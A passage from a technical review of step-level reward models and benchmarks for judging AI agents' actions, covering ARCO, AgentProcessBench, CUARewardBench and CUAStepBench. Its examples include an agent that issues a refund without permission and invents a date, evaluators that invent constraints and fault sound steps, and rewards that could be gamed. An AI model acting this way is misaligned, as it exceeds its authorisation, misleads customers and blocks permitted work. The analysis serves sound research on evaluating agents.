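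A developer can instead credit each step with the change in the estimate. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes an earlier agent method that does this, SPA-RL, in which a small network estimates progress between 0 and 1 and each step earns the increase. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that a step's advantage, meaning how much it improves the expected result, can serve as an optimal process reward, whereas rewarding the expected result itself can lead to a worse policy. An agent rewarded that way could, for instance, collect more reward by lingering where its expected result is high.

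These changes always add up to the outcome minus the initial expectation. The refund agent started with a 0.80 chance of success, and its steps changed that by 0, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.02, for a total of 0.20.

Small changes in the success rate are hard to measure. When the rate is near 50 percent, detecting a rise of 5 percentage points at two standard errors takes about 800 continuations from before the step and 800 from after it. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the effects of single steps by replaying episodes from intermediate points. They used 499 episodes in which a coding agent looked for the files it needed to change. The effects were too weak to locate the decisive steps with a feasible number of replays, and the variation between replays depended much more on the task than on the step. An evaluator trained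 on estimated success may therefore learn much more about which tasks are hard than about which steps are good.

### A model that writes and scores its own criteria

In *ARCO*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) aim to learn criteria as well as scores, mainly from outcomes. Their agents answer questions that require several linked facts, such as the founding year of the university where a professor taught. At each step the agent either searches, which returns one passage, or submits an answer. It can search up to three times, or six on the hardest set. The outcome is 1 if the answer exactly matches the correct one and 0 otherwise.

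The evaluator is a small language model with two output parts, called heads. The first head reads the question, the history and the proposed action, and writes three criteria for judging that action, such as whether a search targets the right person. The second head reads the same text and the criteria, averages the model's internal representation of them into one vector, and turns that vector into three numbers between −1 and 1, one per criterion. The step's score $s_t$ is the mean of these numbers. The evaluator writes its own rubric here, but a shop that wants to enforce its refund policy needs to supply the rubric.

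The policy and the evaluator both start with supervised training, or warm-up. GPT-4o-mini attempts the training questions, and a stronger model, GPT-5.4, acts as the teacher, writing criteria and scores for every step. Tian and colleagues chose a weak model for the attempts because a near-perfect one would give the evaluator almost no bad actions to learn from. The policy learns to copy the actions in successful attempts, and the evaluator learns to write the teacher's criteria and predict its scores. The teacher sees the whole attempt and its outcome, and is instructed to make the step scores add up to that outcome. If they don't, a later adjustment corrects them.

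After the warm-up, the policy attempts a batch of questions, the evaluator scores every step, and both models train on the same batch. The evaluator's loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{B}}\Big(\sum_t s_t - R(\tau)\Big)^2 + \lambda_\mu\,\text{KL},$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is the batch and $R(\tau)$ the outcome of trajectory $\tau$. Scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 in a successful attempt add up to 1.4 and contribute 0.16. The second term penalises the evaluator for moving its word probabilities away from those of a frozen copy made after the warm-up. Without it, the evaluator could reduce the first term by writing meaningless criteria that happened to produce convenient scores. The penalty applies only to the wording, and the scores are free to move.

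For the first few epochs, the policy trains on outcomes alone while the evaluator adapts to the policy's new attempts. Training then switches to the dense step scores. Each action's reward is the sum of the scores from that step onwards, minus the average of that sum for actions at the same position in the batch's other attempts, so a first search is compared with other first searches. Updating both models together is meant to keep the evaluator accurate as the policy's mistakes change. For example, an agent that has learned to search may start to fail by searching for the wrong person.

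### Six small leads

Tian and colleagues trained two policies, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, on 2,000 questions from each of three sets and evaluated them on 500. They compared ARCO with two methods that use only the outcome, three that use a fixed proprietary judge to score whole trajectories against a rubric, and Xi and colleagues' step values. Every method started from the same warm-up. The table gives the percentage of exact matches and includes only the best baseline of each kind.

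| Questions, policy | Warm-up only | Outcome only | Trajectory rubric | Step values | ARCO | ARCO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen | 35.4 | 41.0 | 38.0 | 38.6 | 42.8 | 1.8 |
| HotpotQA, Llama | 28.0 | 35.0 | 30.2 | 29.4 | 36.4 | 1.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, Qwen | 60.8 | 63.4 | 61.4 | 62.0 | 65.2 | 1.8 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, Llama | 51.0 | 58.2 | 53.8 | 49.6 | 59.6 | 1.4 |
| MuSiQue, Qwen | 23.2 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 27.4 | 0.8 |
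| MuSiQue, Llama | 12.6 | 18.8 | 16.0 | 16.6 | 21.6 | 2.8 |

ARCO came first in all six settings, but a lead of 1.8 points is only nine of the 500 questions. A score of 42.8 percent on 500 questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.428 \times 0.572 / 500}$, or 2.2 points, and the difference between two independent scores of that size has a standard error of about 3 points. The comparison is more precise than that because the methods answered the same questions, but how much more depends on how often two methods disagree, which Tian and colleagues don't report. If they disagreed on 50 of the 500 questions, the standard error of the lead would be 1.4 points, and only the 2.8-point lead would reach about two standard errors.

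Averaged across the six settings, ARCO leads each of the two outcome-only methods by 2.3 points, which is stronger evidence than the result from any single setting. The standard error is about 1.2 points if all 3,000 answers are treated as independent, but they aren't fully independent because the two policies answered the same questions.

Apart from sampling error, the reported scores are probably too high, because for every method Tian and colleagues picked the training checkpoint that scored best on the same 500 questions they report. If five checkpoints were equally good and their scores had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the best would on average score 1.6 points too high, which is about the size of most of the leads. Picking the best checkpoint helps every method, but not necessarily by the same amount. The results table also gives a single figure per setting and doesn't show how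 much scores would vary across repeated training runs.

ARCO beats the step values by a wider margin, 5 to 10 points with Llama. But on 2WikiMultiHopQA with Llama, training with the step values left the policy slightly worse than the warm-up alone, so this baseline may have been poorly tuned for the task. The safest conclusion is that ARCO trains these policies at least as well as outcome rewards do, and probably slightly better.

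### Why the sum does not settle the credit

A better policy doesn't show that the step scores are right. If a successful attempt has two steps, a search and an answer, the loss is zero whenever their scores add up to 1. Scores of (0.9, 0.1) mostly credit the search and scores of (0.1, 0.9) mostly credit the answer, but both give zero loss. The same ambiguity exists within a step, because the loss depends only on the mean of the three criterion scores. Criterion scores of (0.9, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) give the same loss, even though they indicate different strengths and weaknesses.

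More varied trajectories give only limited help in scoring individual steps, because the evaluator reads the history when it scores each one. Suppose the agent can search well or badly and then answer well or badly, and only the answer affects the outcome. If each action had one fixed score, fitting all four combinations would force the two searches to score the same and the good answer to score 1 more than the bad one. Adding 0.5 to every search score and subtracting 0.5 from every answer score would leave the totals unchanged, but ARCO's comparison with other steps at the same position removes such a shift. When scores can depend on the history, however, the evaluator can give the good search 0.9 and the bad search 0.1, then give a good answer 0.1 after the good search and 0.9 after the bad one. The totals still match the outcomes, so the loss alone can't rule out these scores, however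 much data there is.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie show that training with the same squared loss yields accurate predictions of a policy's expected total reward, provided that the training data sufficiently cover the situations the policy will encounter and the actions it will take. This guarantee applies only to the total, so two evaluators that always predict the same total satisfy it equally well, even if they divide that total differently among the steps.

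Shared parameters probably partly determine how the evaluator divides credit among steps. One network scores every step of every question, so it can learn a general pattern, such as that repeated searches are wasteful, more easily than a separate arbitrary split for each attempt. That pattern may still be wrong. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, call this loss ill-posed because there are far fewer outcomes than steps. They train on random subsets of steps, which amounts to adding a penalty for uneven scores. In its strongest form, the penalty is 0.64 for both (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and 0 for (0.5, 0.5). The penalty selects a single answer by assuming that credit is roughly even, so it doesn't identify which step mattered.

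The warm-up labels probably matter most in ARCO. The derivative of the squared loss with respect to each step's score is the same for every step, $2(\sum_t s_t - R)$. If the evaluator initially scores the two steps of a successful run ($R = 1$) at 0.9 and 0.3, the loss pushes both scores down equally, towards 0.8 and 0.2, and the gap between them stays the same. Because the scores depend on shared parameters, the actual changes can be unequal, but nothing in the loss systematically corrects a bad split learned from GPT-5.4's labels. Tian and colleagues' ablations remove the criteria, hold them fixed, or hide the history from the evaluator. None removes the teacher's scores or freezes the evaluator after the warm-up, so the contributions of the teacher and of joint updating remain unknown.

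The teacher's split may be unreliable because the teacher judged the steps with hindsight. He et al. gave judges different amounts of information about the same episodes, and the judges systematically shifted blame when they could see later steps. In ARCO the teacher must also make the scores fit the outcome. If the agent searches well twice and then misreads the last passage, the scores must add up to 0, so any credit for the searches requires an equal penalty elsewhere.

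The sum constraint limits ARCO even on the example Tian and colleagues use to motivate it. They object that an outcome reward treats an agent that luckily guesses the year 1755 the same as one that searches for it methodically. Under the constraint, each attempt's step scores must still add up to 1, so the lucky guess, a single step, receives the full 1, while the methodical agent's steps share the same amount. Similarly, if an attempt succeeds after the agent issues a refund without permission, any points that step loses for breaking the store policy must be added to another step.

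How the evaluator splits the outcome among the steps matters less for training the policy. If the scores add up exactly to the outcome, the reward for a step is the outcome minus the scores of the earlier steps. Those earlier scores are already fixed when the agent chooses its next action, so they can't favour one action over another. Apart from an effect of averaging searches and final actions separately, the policy moves on average in the same direction as under an outcome reward, and the split affects only how noisy the training is. Surprisingly, larger evaluators did not train a better policy on HotpotQA. The Qwen policy reached 42.8 percent with evaluators of 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, and 42.0 percent with one of 8 billion. Tian and colleagues suggest that small evaluators write good enough criteria and keep pace with the policy more easily. This may also be partly because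 the quality of the step scores has little influence on the policy, for the reason given above.

However, the scores don't add up exactly on new questions. With the Qwen policy on HotpotQA, answers scored 0.33 higher in correct attempts than in wrong ones, and searches scored 0.07 higher. For attempts with three searches, the total gap is about 0.54, but an exact fit would require a gap of 1. Across the six settings, the final answer scored higher in a correct attempt than in a wrong one 82 to 87 percent of the time. For searches, this happened only 58 to 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

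Tian and colleagues attribute the weak search scores to the sum constraint, which doesn't specify how to distribute credit. Emadi (2026) gives a more general reason in *The Critical Horizon*. Under his model, each later step obscures some of the evidence about an earlier one, so the information the outcome carries about a step shrinks exponentially with the number of steps that follow it. If each step preserves 85 percent of the information, 61 percent remains after three steps and 4 percent after twenty. This doesn't contradict Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, because the amount of data needed for good coverage also grows exponentially in Emadi's setting. Still, a good search can precede a wrong answer, so even a perfect judge of searches would predict outcomes imperfectly. The low figure shows that ARCO's search scores are poor predictors of success, but they may still judge the searches accurately.

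### Looking for the weakest step

Adding up scores also assumes that a good step can make up for a bad one, which isn't true in a proof. Emadi gives the example of a process with 100 steps, each 99 percent likely to be correct. On average 99 steps are correct, but the chance that all 100 are correct is 37 percent.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, build this idea into an evaluator for mathematics, trained on final answers. They assume that a solution is correct only if every step is. After each step $t$ the evaluator predicts the probability $p_t$ that the solution already contains an error. The method combines these into one prediction for the whole solution, giving more weight to the higher probabilities:

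$$\hat{p} = \sum_t w_t\,p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}.$$

Training then compares $\hat{p}$ with whether the final answer was wrong. The plain average of the probabilities 0.1 and 0.9 is 0.5, but the formula gives 0.65 when $\alpha$ is 1 and 0.89 when $\alpha$ is 0.2, which is close to the maximum of 0.9.

This resolves the ambiguity for successes, because a correct answer gives zero loss only if every $p_t$ is zero. A failure doesn't reveal which step was wrong, since assigning probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 to two steps gives the same total in either order. The evaluator has to learn that from sound openings that also occur in successful solutions. Jia, Fang and colleagues prove that the true labels are the only minimum of the expected loss, except in cases that never occur, if sound openings aren't too much more common in failures than in successes and $\alpha$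 is small enough.

In practice, a small $\alpha$ causes trouble. When trained with the plain maximum, the evaluator soon predicted almost no error until the last step and then judged the whole solution there, which is enough to predict the outcome. The main experiments use $\alpha = 1$, where the largest weight can be only 2.7 times the smallest, so the method is closer to averaging than the name "weakest link" suggests. If the first error in a ten-step solution comes at step nine, even perfect predictions give $\hat{p} = 0.40$, so training on that solution also pushes the predictions for the eight correct steps towards "wrong".

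The method still beat other evaluators trained on outcomes. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 38.1 for the next best. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the scores were 37.6 and 30.9. Jia, Fang and colleagues chose $\alpha$ using human error labels from one of the four test sets, so the method was not entirely free of step labels. On the hardest set, the larger evaluator located the first error in only 11.3 percent of flawed solutions. In a separate experiment with another base model, the researchers replaced final-answer labels with a label for whether people had found any error in the solution. This evaluator scored 64.3, close to one trained on the step labels. Mislabelling a fifth of the "correct" solutions lowered the score only to 62.0.

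The weakest-link assumption fits agents less well, because they can often recover from a poor step and succeed. For mathematics, Jia, Fang and colleagues propose removing retracted steps before scoring. They haven't tested this, and an agent can't retract a refund it has already paid. Successful attempts also often contain faulty steps, as Cao and colleagues found when they counted procedural breaches. A weakest-link evaluator trained on final outcomes would learn to treat an unauthorised refund in a successful attempt as correct.

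## Checking evaluators against human labels for each step

An evaluator that predicts outcomes well may still misjudge individual steps, so researchers also test evaluators on steps directly. They have people label steps in recorded trajectories, then count how often the evaluator's verdicts match the labels. This doesn't require running the agent again, but the score depends heavily on which steps people labelled and how the benchmark counts matches. On part of one benchmark, for example, a rule that calls every step correct would outscore most of the models tested.

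### Ranking an expert's action against four others

Kim, Chae and colleagues built WebRewardBench to test evaluators that judge a web agent's action before it runs. Each of its 776 items shows one moment in a web task and five possible actions, one that an expert took and four that models proposed. Of these items, 707 come from the demonstrations in Mind2Web and 69 come from WebArena, for which the researchers recorded the expert trajectories themselves.

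The evaluator scores all five actions, and the benchmark reports three measures. Step accuracy is the share of items in which the expert's action gets the highest score. Mean reciprocal rank averages a value that is 1 if the expert's action ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, 1/3 if it ranks third, and so on. Trajectory accuracy is the share of tasks in which the expert's action gets the highest score at every step. Ranking the actions at random would give a step accuracy of 20 percent and a mean reciprocal rank of 45.7 percent.

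The table shows results for evaluators that read the page as text and used a reference checklist supplied with the benchmark. The Mind2Web columns cover the subset from unfamiliar domains.

| Evaluator | Mind2Web: rank | Step | Trajectory | WebArena: rank | Step | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 60.3 | 40.3 | 5.8 | 55.2 | 37.7 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 63.3 | 40.8 | 12.4 | 60.0 | 39.1 | 15.0 |
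| GPT-4o, prompted | 70.2 | 51.3 | 11.6 | 69.7 | 53.6 | 15.0 |
| Web-Shepherd, 3 billion parameters | 87.2 | 79.1 | 47.1 | 91.1 | 85.5 | 60.0 |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion parameters | 91.3 | 85.9 | 61.2 | 97.8 | 95.7 | 85.0 |

The trained evaluators lead by a wide margin, but a narrower one than the introduction to the Web-Shepherd paper suggests. The introduction compares Web-Shepherd's 85.0 percent trajectory accuracy on WebArena with 5.0 percent for GPT-4o-mini, which got 15.0 percent when it had the same text and checklist. The published percentages also imply that the WebArena part has only 20 tasks, so 85.0 percent is 17 of them. The larger Web-Shepherd model got three of the 69 steps wrong, each in a different task.

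Trajectory accuracy falls quickly as tasks get longer. If an evaluator ranks each step correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets all $n$ steps right with probability $p^n$. At 0.9 per step, that is 0.39 for nine steps, the median length of a medium-difficulty task in Web-Shepherd's training data, and 0.12 for the 20 steps of a typical hard task. The benchmark's tasks average 3.5 steps. On the Mind2Web subset, the larger Web-Shepherd model ranks 85.9 percent of steps correctly. If its errors were independent, it would get every step right about 59 percent of the time over 3.5 steps, close to the 61.2 percent observed, and about 5 percent of the time over 20 steps. An agent can often recover from a poor click, so the evaluator doesn't have to be right every time, but the agent may not recover if a wrong ranking leads it to buy a nonrefundable ticket.

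GPT-4o-mini and two Qwen models proposed the rejected actions, and GPT-4o-mini and the larger Qwen model also appear in the results as judges. This weakens the comparison between trained and prompted evaluators, because a model may well rate an action highly if it would have chosen that action itself. Without a checklist, GPT-4o-mini ranked the expert's action first on only 5.8 percent of WebArena steps, far below the 20 percent expected from random ranking. A preference for its own proposals could explain this, and so could tied ratings if the benchmark counts them as losses. Such a preference doesn't fully explain the prompted models' low scores, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposed none of the rejected actions and did no better than GPT-4o-mini when both had checklists.

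Web-Shepherd has the opposite advantage, because two of the three models that proposed the benchmark's rejected actions also proposed rejected actions for Web-Shepherd's training data. In both datasets, a language model wrote the expert's thoughts after the fact. Any quirk that separates expert actions from rejected ones in training is therefore likely to separate them in the test too. The WebArena results show that the evaluator works on unfamiliar websites, but they don't show how well it would judge mistakes by a different kind of agent.

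### Labelling every step of a trajectory

A ranking shows whether an action is better than the alternatives, but not whether it is good. In AgentProcessBench, by Fan and colleagues, the evaluator instead reads a complete trajectory, including the tool results, and labels every step without comparing it to alternatives. The 1,000 trajectories are split equally among HotpotQA, GAIA's research questions, BFCL's multi-turn tool tasks, and τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench.

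A step gets +1 if it is correct and clearly advances the task, for example by calling the right tool or correcting an earlier mistake. It gets 0 if it is reasonable but has little or no clear effect, for example opening a valid link that returns an error. It gets −1 if it is wrong or harmful, which includes inventing evidence, breaking a policy and repeating a failed action unchanged.

An error-propagation rule also assigns −1 to every later step that depends on a wrong step, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unaffected by it. In the refund example, step 3 gets −1 because the agent paid without asking. Step 4 would get −1 even if it had left out the invented date and truthfully told the customer that the shop had refunded 54 dollars, because it builds on the unauthorised refund.

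This rule gives annotators a consistent way to label sound work on a faulty basis, which they could easily have labeled differently. But the label no longer describes the step alone. Under the three-criterion rubric for the refund desk, the truthful message would get full marks, so an evaluator that applied the rubric correctly would disagree with the benchmark. A developer who uses a rubric to judge each step on its own merits should therefore expect a lower score on AgentProcessBench, even from a perfect evaluator.

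Fan and colleagues report two measures. Step accuracy is the share of all steps, pooled across trajectories, where the evaluator's label matches the human one. First-error accuracy is the share of trajectories where the evaluator puts the first −1 at the same step as the annotators, or correctly gives no −1. If the human labels for the refund are 0, +1, −1, −1 and the evaluator returns 0, +1, +1, −1, its step accuracy is 75 percent. Its first-error accuracy is zero, because it marked the invented date at step 4 as an error but not the unauthorised payment at step 3.

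Of the 20 models tested, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with thinking enabled had the best results, with 81.6 percent step accuracy and 65.8 percent first-error accuracy. The gap matters because a developer who wants to stop or repair a trajectory needs to know where it first went wrong. On the longest quarter of trajectories in each source, the models' step accuracy fell by 4 to 13 points and their first-error accuracy by 11 to 22 points.

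The labels also show why the share of correct steps is a poor measure of an agent. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 completed the fewest tasks of the five agents, yet had a relatively high share of correct steps. Fan and colleagues found that it tended to give up early on hard tasks, before further errors could accumulate.

### The score of a rule that never finds fault

As noted earlier, a rule that labels every step +1 would match about 63 percent of the human labels overall, but its score varies widely between the four sources. On BFCL, the 148 failed attempts averaged 9.6 steps, of which 64.3 percent were correct, and the 102 successful attempts averaged 11.5 steps, of which 91.8 percent were correct. The rule's step accuracy is therefore

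$$\frac{148 \times 9.6 \times 0.643 + 102 \times 11.5 \times 0.918}{148 \times 9.6 + 102 \times 11.5} \approx 0.77.$$

Only three of the 20 models did better on BFCL: Gemini 3 Flash Preview with and without thinking, and Kimi-K2.5 with thinking. The table also gives the same estimate for the other sources. All figures except those in the last column are step accuracies.

| Evaluator | HotpotQA | GAIA | BFCL | τ²-bench | All steps | First error |
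|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels every step +1 | 53 | 38 | 77 | 66 | 63 | see below |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, thinking | 75.8 | 79.7 | 81.8 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 65.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5, thinking | 70.6 | 66.6 | 79.8 | 78.3 | 75.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 72.3 | 70.9 | 64.9 | 75.2 | 71.0 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 70.0 | 53.1 | 73.2 | 71.8 | 68.5 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6 | 35.8 | 65.0 | 57.9 | 55.9 | 38.9 |

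Over all steps, eight of the 20 models score below the rule, and all eight are open models. Comparing models with the rule also changes how a model's results compare across sources. Qwen3-4B scores 65.0 percent on BFCL and 35.8 percent on GAIA, but it is 12 points below the rule on BFCL and only 2 points below it on GAIA. Most of the difference between its two scores comes from how often the agents went wrong.

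An evaluator can score below the rule and still be useful. Out of 1,000 typical BFCL steps, about 767 are correct, 192 wrong and 41 neutral. An evaluator that catches 70 percent of the wrong steps, wrongly faults 20 percent of the correct ones and mislabels every neutral one would match the human labels on 134 wrong steps and 614 correct ones, for a step accuracy of 74.8 percent. This is lower than the rule's score, although the evaluator finds 134 errors and the rule finds none. Step accuracy gives a false alarm the same weight as a missed error, so when most steps are correct, even a modest false alarm rate can outweigh a good detection rate. Reporting accuracy separately for correct, neutral and wrong steps would avoid this problem.

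First-error accuracy has this problem too, but to a lesser degree. The rule gets credit for every trajectory in which the annotators found no wrong step. If every failed attempt contains at least one wrong step, these trajectories make up at most 47 percent of the total, the share of attempts that succeeded. The figure is probably lower, since some successful attempts also contain wrong steps. Ten of the 11 open models have a first-error accuracy below 47 percent. Much of their scores of around 40 percent may therefore come from trajectories with no error to find.

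### Errors that pass as correct steps

Fan and colleagues compared the labels of Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking with human labels and found that both models used +1 too often. The bias was stronger in the Qwen model, and they consider it the main reason for that model's lower accuracy. This bias is worrying because missed errors are the most harmful mistakes, both when the score decides whether an action goes ahead and when it serves as a training reward. Step accuracy barely penalizes the bias on sources where most steps are correct.

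The mistakes they describe include small factual errors buried in long messages, repeated failures without a change of strategy, and subtle misuse of tools. The models also sometimes made the opposite mistake, inventing constraints that no instruction contained and faulting steps that were fine.

Neutral steps were the hardest to label, and the models often marked them +1. For example, the refund agent first opened the newer order and didn't find the bottle, which suggests a 0. But this step ruled out one of only two orders, and the instructions give +1 to a step that reduces the remaining uncertainty. Fan and colleagues say neutral steps are hard to label because their value often becomes clear only later, for instance when the agent uses what it retrieved. However, their prompt tells the evaluator to judge each step on what was known at the time, so an evaluator that follows it strictly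 can't use later steps to decide whether a step was neutral.

Neutral steps are also rare, about 5 percent of the total according to the published shares. An evaluator that never used the neutral label would lose at most about 5 points of step accuracy, so a high score is weak evidence that it can tell exploration from error.

### Good steps in failures and bad steps in successes

Since failed attempts contain far more wrong steps than successful ones, an evaluator can also do fairly well on AgentProcessBench by guessing whether an attempt succeeded and marking its steps accordingly. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this in *CUARewardBench* by having labellers deliberately include bad steps from successful trajectories and good steps from failed ones. The benchmark tests evaluators of computer-using agents, which operate desktop software by looking at screenshots, clicking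 and typing. It contains 272 trajectories with human verdicts on the outcome, and 346 labelled steps.

They define a step as good if it raises the probability of success and bad if it lowers it. This forecasting sense of a good step can conflict with the sense used in AgentProcessBench. For example, the unauthorised refund would count as good because it raised the chance of success by the τ-bench standard from 0.90 to 0.98, but Fan and colleagues would label it −1 for breaking the store policy. The same two evaluators could therefore rank in opposite orders on the two benchmarks.

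Lin and colleagues labelled only key steps. A key good step helps a great deal and is one the agent was unlikely to think of. A key bad step does serious harm but looks reasonable. They left out most of the redundant steps, which did less damage and were hard to identify consistently. The labels cover 182 good steps and 164 bad ones, so a rule that called every step good would be 52.6 percent accurate. Raw accuracy is therefore more informative here than on BFCL.

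Seven models did both tasks with the same prompt. GLM-4.5V, the best of them, judged 80.1 percent of outcomes correctly but only 66.9 percent of steps. Four others also did 11 to 16 points worse on steps than on outcomes, and the remaining two scored below 60 percent on both. Part of this gap must come from the choice of steps, since the labellers looked for bad actions that seem sensible. Even so, we can't assume that an evaluator is as accurate on the steps where a second opinion would be most useful as it is on outcomes.

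Models that judge steps more accurately also tend to judge final results more accurately. Fan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.814 between the two accuracies among their 20 models. With so few models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.58 to 0.92. The same kind of calculation gives a correlation of 0.89 for the seven models in CUARewardBench, even though most of them have a gap of more than 10 points between the two accuracies. A correlation measures whether the same models do better on both tasks, so it would be just as high if every model scored 30 points lower on steps.

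The link between outcome accuracy and step accuracy probably also reflects general ability. The 20 models range from a 3-billion-parameter Llama to large proprietary systems, and a much more capable model is likely to be better at both tasks. Among models of similar strength, outcome accuracy is a weaker guide to step accuracy. In Fan and colleagues' tests, some Llama and Qwen models judged outcomes about equally well, at around 57 percent, but differed markedly in step accuracy. Combining step and outcome verdicts also improved the choice among eight attempts at GAIA tasks, which would be unlikely if the step labels only restated the outcome.

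### Training the outcome verdict alone

A correlation between models doesn't show whether improving one ability improves the other. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* by training evaluators only to judge outcomes. The evaluator reads a trajectory, writes its reasoning, labels each step and then gives a verdict on the result. Its reward is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels. Group-relative training reinforces the whole response, so if careful checking of steps leads to better verdicts, the evaluator should learn to check steps carefully.

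This worked very well in mathematics. On ProcessBench, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 63.8 to 77.7, and its thinking version from 60.3 to 85.2. The gains were smaller on AgentProcessBench, where the first-error accuracy of three models rose by 2.5, 5.4 and 4.5 points. Fan, Cong and colleagues attribute the difference to how tightly steps and outcomes are linked. A proof with a wrong answer normally contains a wrong line, but an agent can fail because it left something out or searched in the wrong place, even if no single step is clearly invalid.

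They express this as a lower bound on how much the evaluator's reasoning $Z$ must reveal about the true step labels $Y$:

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \ge H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R).$$

Here $D$ is the true outcome and $R$ is what the model has taken in before it starts to reason. The right-hand side, in bits, is the uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning, minus a term that grows with the verdict's error rate $P_e$, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the step labels were known. Suppose two outcomes are equally likely before reasoning (1 bit) and the verdict is wrong 10 percent of the time (0.47 bits). If the step labels fully determine the outcome, the reasoning must carry at least 0.53 bits about them. But if knowing every step label would still leave the odds at 80 to 20 (0.72 bits), the bound is negative and guarantees nothing.

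Even the modest gains on agent tasks are uncertain, because Fan, Cong and colleagues measured lower scores for the untrained models than the original benchmark paper reported. Before training, the thinking version of Qwen3-8B scored 41.5 in their run and 46.0 in the original paper. After training, it scored 46.0, so its gain of 4.5 points is no larger than the difference between the two measurements of the untrained model. The evidence of a gain is stronger for the thinking version of Qwen3-4B-2507, which scored 49.1 after training, compared with 43.7 before training in their run and 44.4 in the original paper.

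In one of their mathematics runs, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's outcome verdicts improved rapidly during training, but its ability to find the first error peaked early and then declined. Tracking only outcome accuracy would have hidden this decline. They suspect that the model had found a shortcut for telling whether a solution was wrong without locating the mistake.

### How the prompt changes the verdicts

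The lean towards positive labels comes partly from the evaluator's instructions. Lin and colleagues compared two prompts for judging steps. In the first, the evaluator is given the trajectory up to the step and the screen immediately afterwards, and must decide whether the step was incorrect or redundant. In the second, it is given the whole trajectory and must review it more strictly, identifying the first error and what the agent should have done instead. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for newer models with the same prompts.

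| Evaluator and prompt | Good steps accepted | Bad steps caught | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, up to the step | 92.3 | 61.6 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5, whole trajectory | 64.8 | 86.0 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, up to the step | 95.1 | 36.6 | 67.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, whole trajectory | 69.8 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, method of Shang and colleagues | 87.8 | 73.9 | 81.3 |

With the stricter prompt, GPT-5 went from missing 38 percent of the bad steps to missing 14 percent, but it also began to reject more than a third of the good ones, and its overall accuracy hardly changed. A claim that a model is biased towards positive labels should therefore specify the prompt. Some models keep the bias under both prompts. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, for example, caught only about a third of the bad steps with either one. The prompts also differ in both their wording and how much of the trajectory they show, so the comparison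 doesn't show which difference matters more.

Shang and colleagues improved on both prompts with a method that groups the trajectory's steps by subgoal. The evaluator scores each action within its group, scores the group's contribution to the task, and multiplies the two scores. The method beats GPT-5's better result by 3.6 points. On 346 steps, a score of 80 percent has a standard error of about 2 points, so this difference is suggestive but not conclusive. The evidence is much stronger for the 14-point improvement over the same Qwen model with the more lenient prompt. But like the stricter prompt, the method uses what happened after the step, so the result doesn't apply to an evaluator that must score an action before it runs.

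Their test of the multiplication also shows how much the results depend on the cut-off between good and bad steps, which they set at 0.4. When they replaced the product of the two scores with the average, the share of bad steps caught fell from 73.9 to 53.5 percent. But the product of two scores below 1 is always lower than their average. For example, an action score of 0.8 and a group score of 0.4 have a product of 0.32, which counts as bad, and an average of 0.60, which counts as good. A higher cut-off for the average might have removed much of the difference.

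### Finding rare errors

Selecting key steps gives a balanced test, but a deployed evaluator has to judge every step, and most steps are correct. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer benchmark, CUAStepBench, in which people labelled every executed step as correct or incorrect. It covers 278 tasks in 177 applications and has 5,634 labelled steps, of which about 500 are errors. Calling every step correct would therefore be right about 91 percent of the time.

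For that reason, Wan and colleagues report F1 for the error steps, which combines precision (the share of flagged steps that are errors) with recall (the share of errors flagged). The rule that never flags a step gets an F1 of 0, and a rule that flags every step gets about 16, with 9 percent precision and 100 percent recall. Their own trained evaluator, SeekJudge-9B, scored 38.0, and their system using larger models scored 45.7. OS-Themis, which they had to adapt because it doesn't normally label steps, scored 15.5, slightly worse than flagging every step.

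SeekJudge-9B scored 74.2 when it judged whole trajectories, nearly twice its score on steps. Part of the gap exists because errors are rare. The evaluator caught 33 percent of the errors and wrongly flagged about 4 percent of the correct steps. If errors were as common as correct steps, the same two rates would give an F1 of 48. Most of the gap would remain, because the evaluator missed two thirds of the errors. The benchmark is also harder than ordinary use, because Wan and colleagues kept tasks on which their own system gave no confident verdict on whether the agent had succeeded.

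Evaluators with similar F1 scores can behave very differently. With Qwen3.6-27B as the underlying model, SeekJudge had an F1 score of 36.3 and the method of Shang and colleagues had 39.9. Out of 500 errors, SeekJudge would find about 154 and raise about 200 false alarms. The other method would find about 286 but raise about 650 false alarms, flagging one in eight correct steps. A shop that has a person review each flagged payment might accept the extra false alarms to catch more errors, but a developer who uses the flags as penalties in training might not, because the agent would often lose reward for correct steps.

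### How far to trust the human labels

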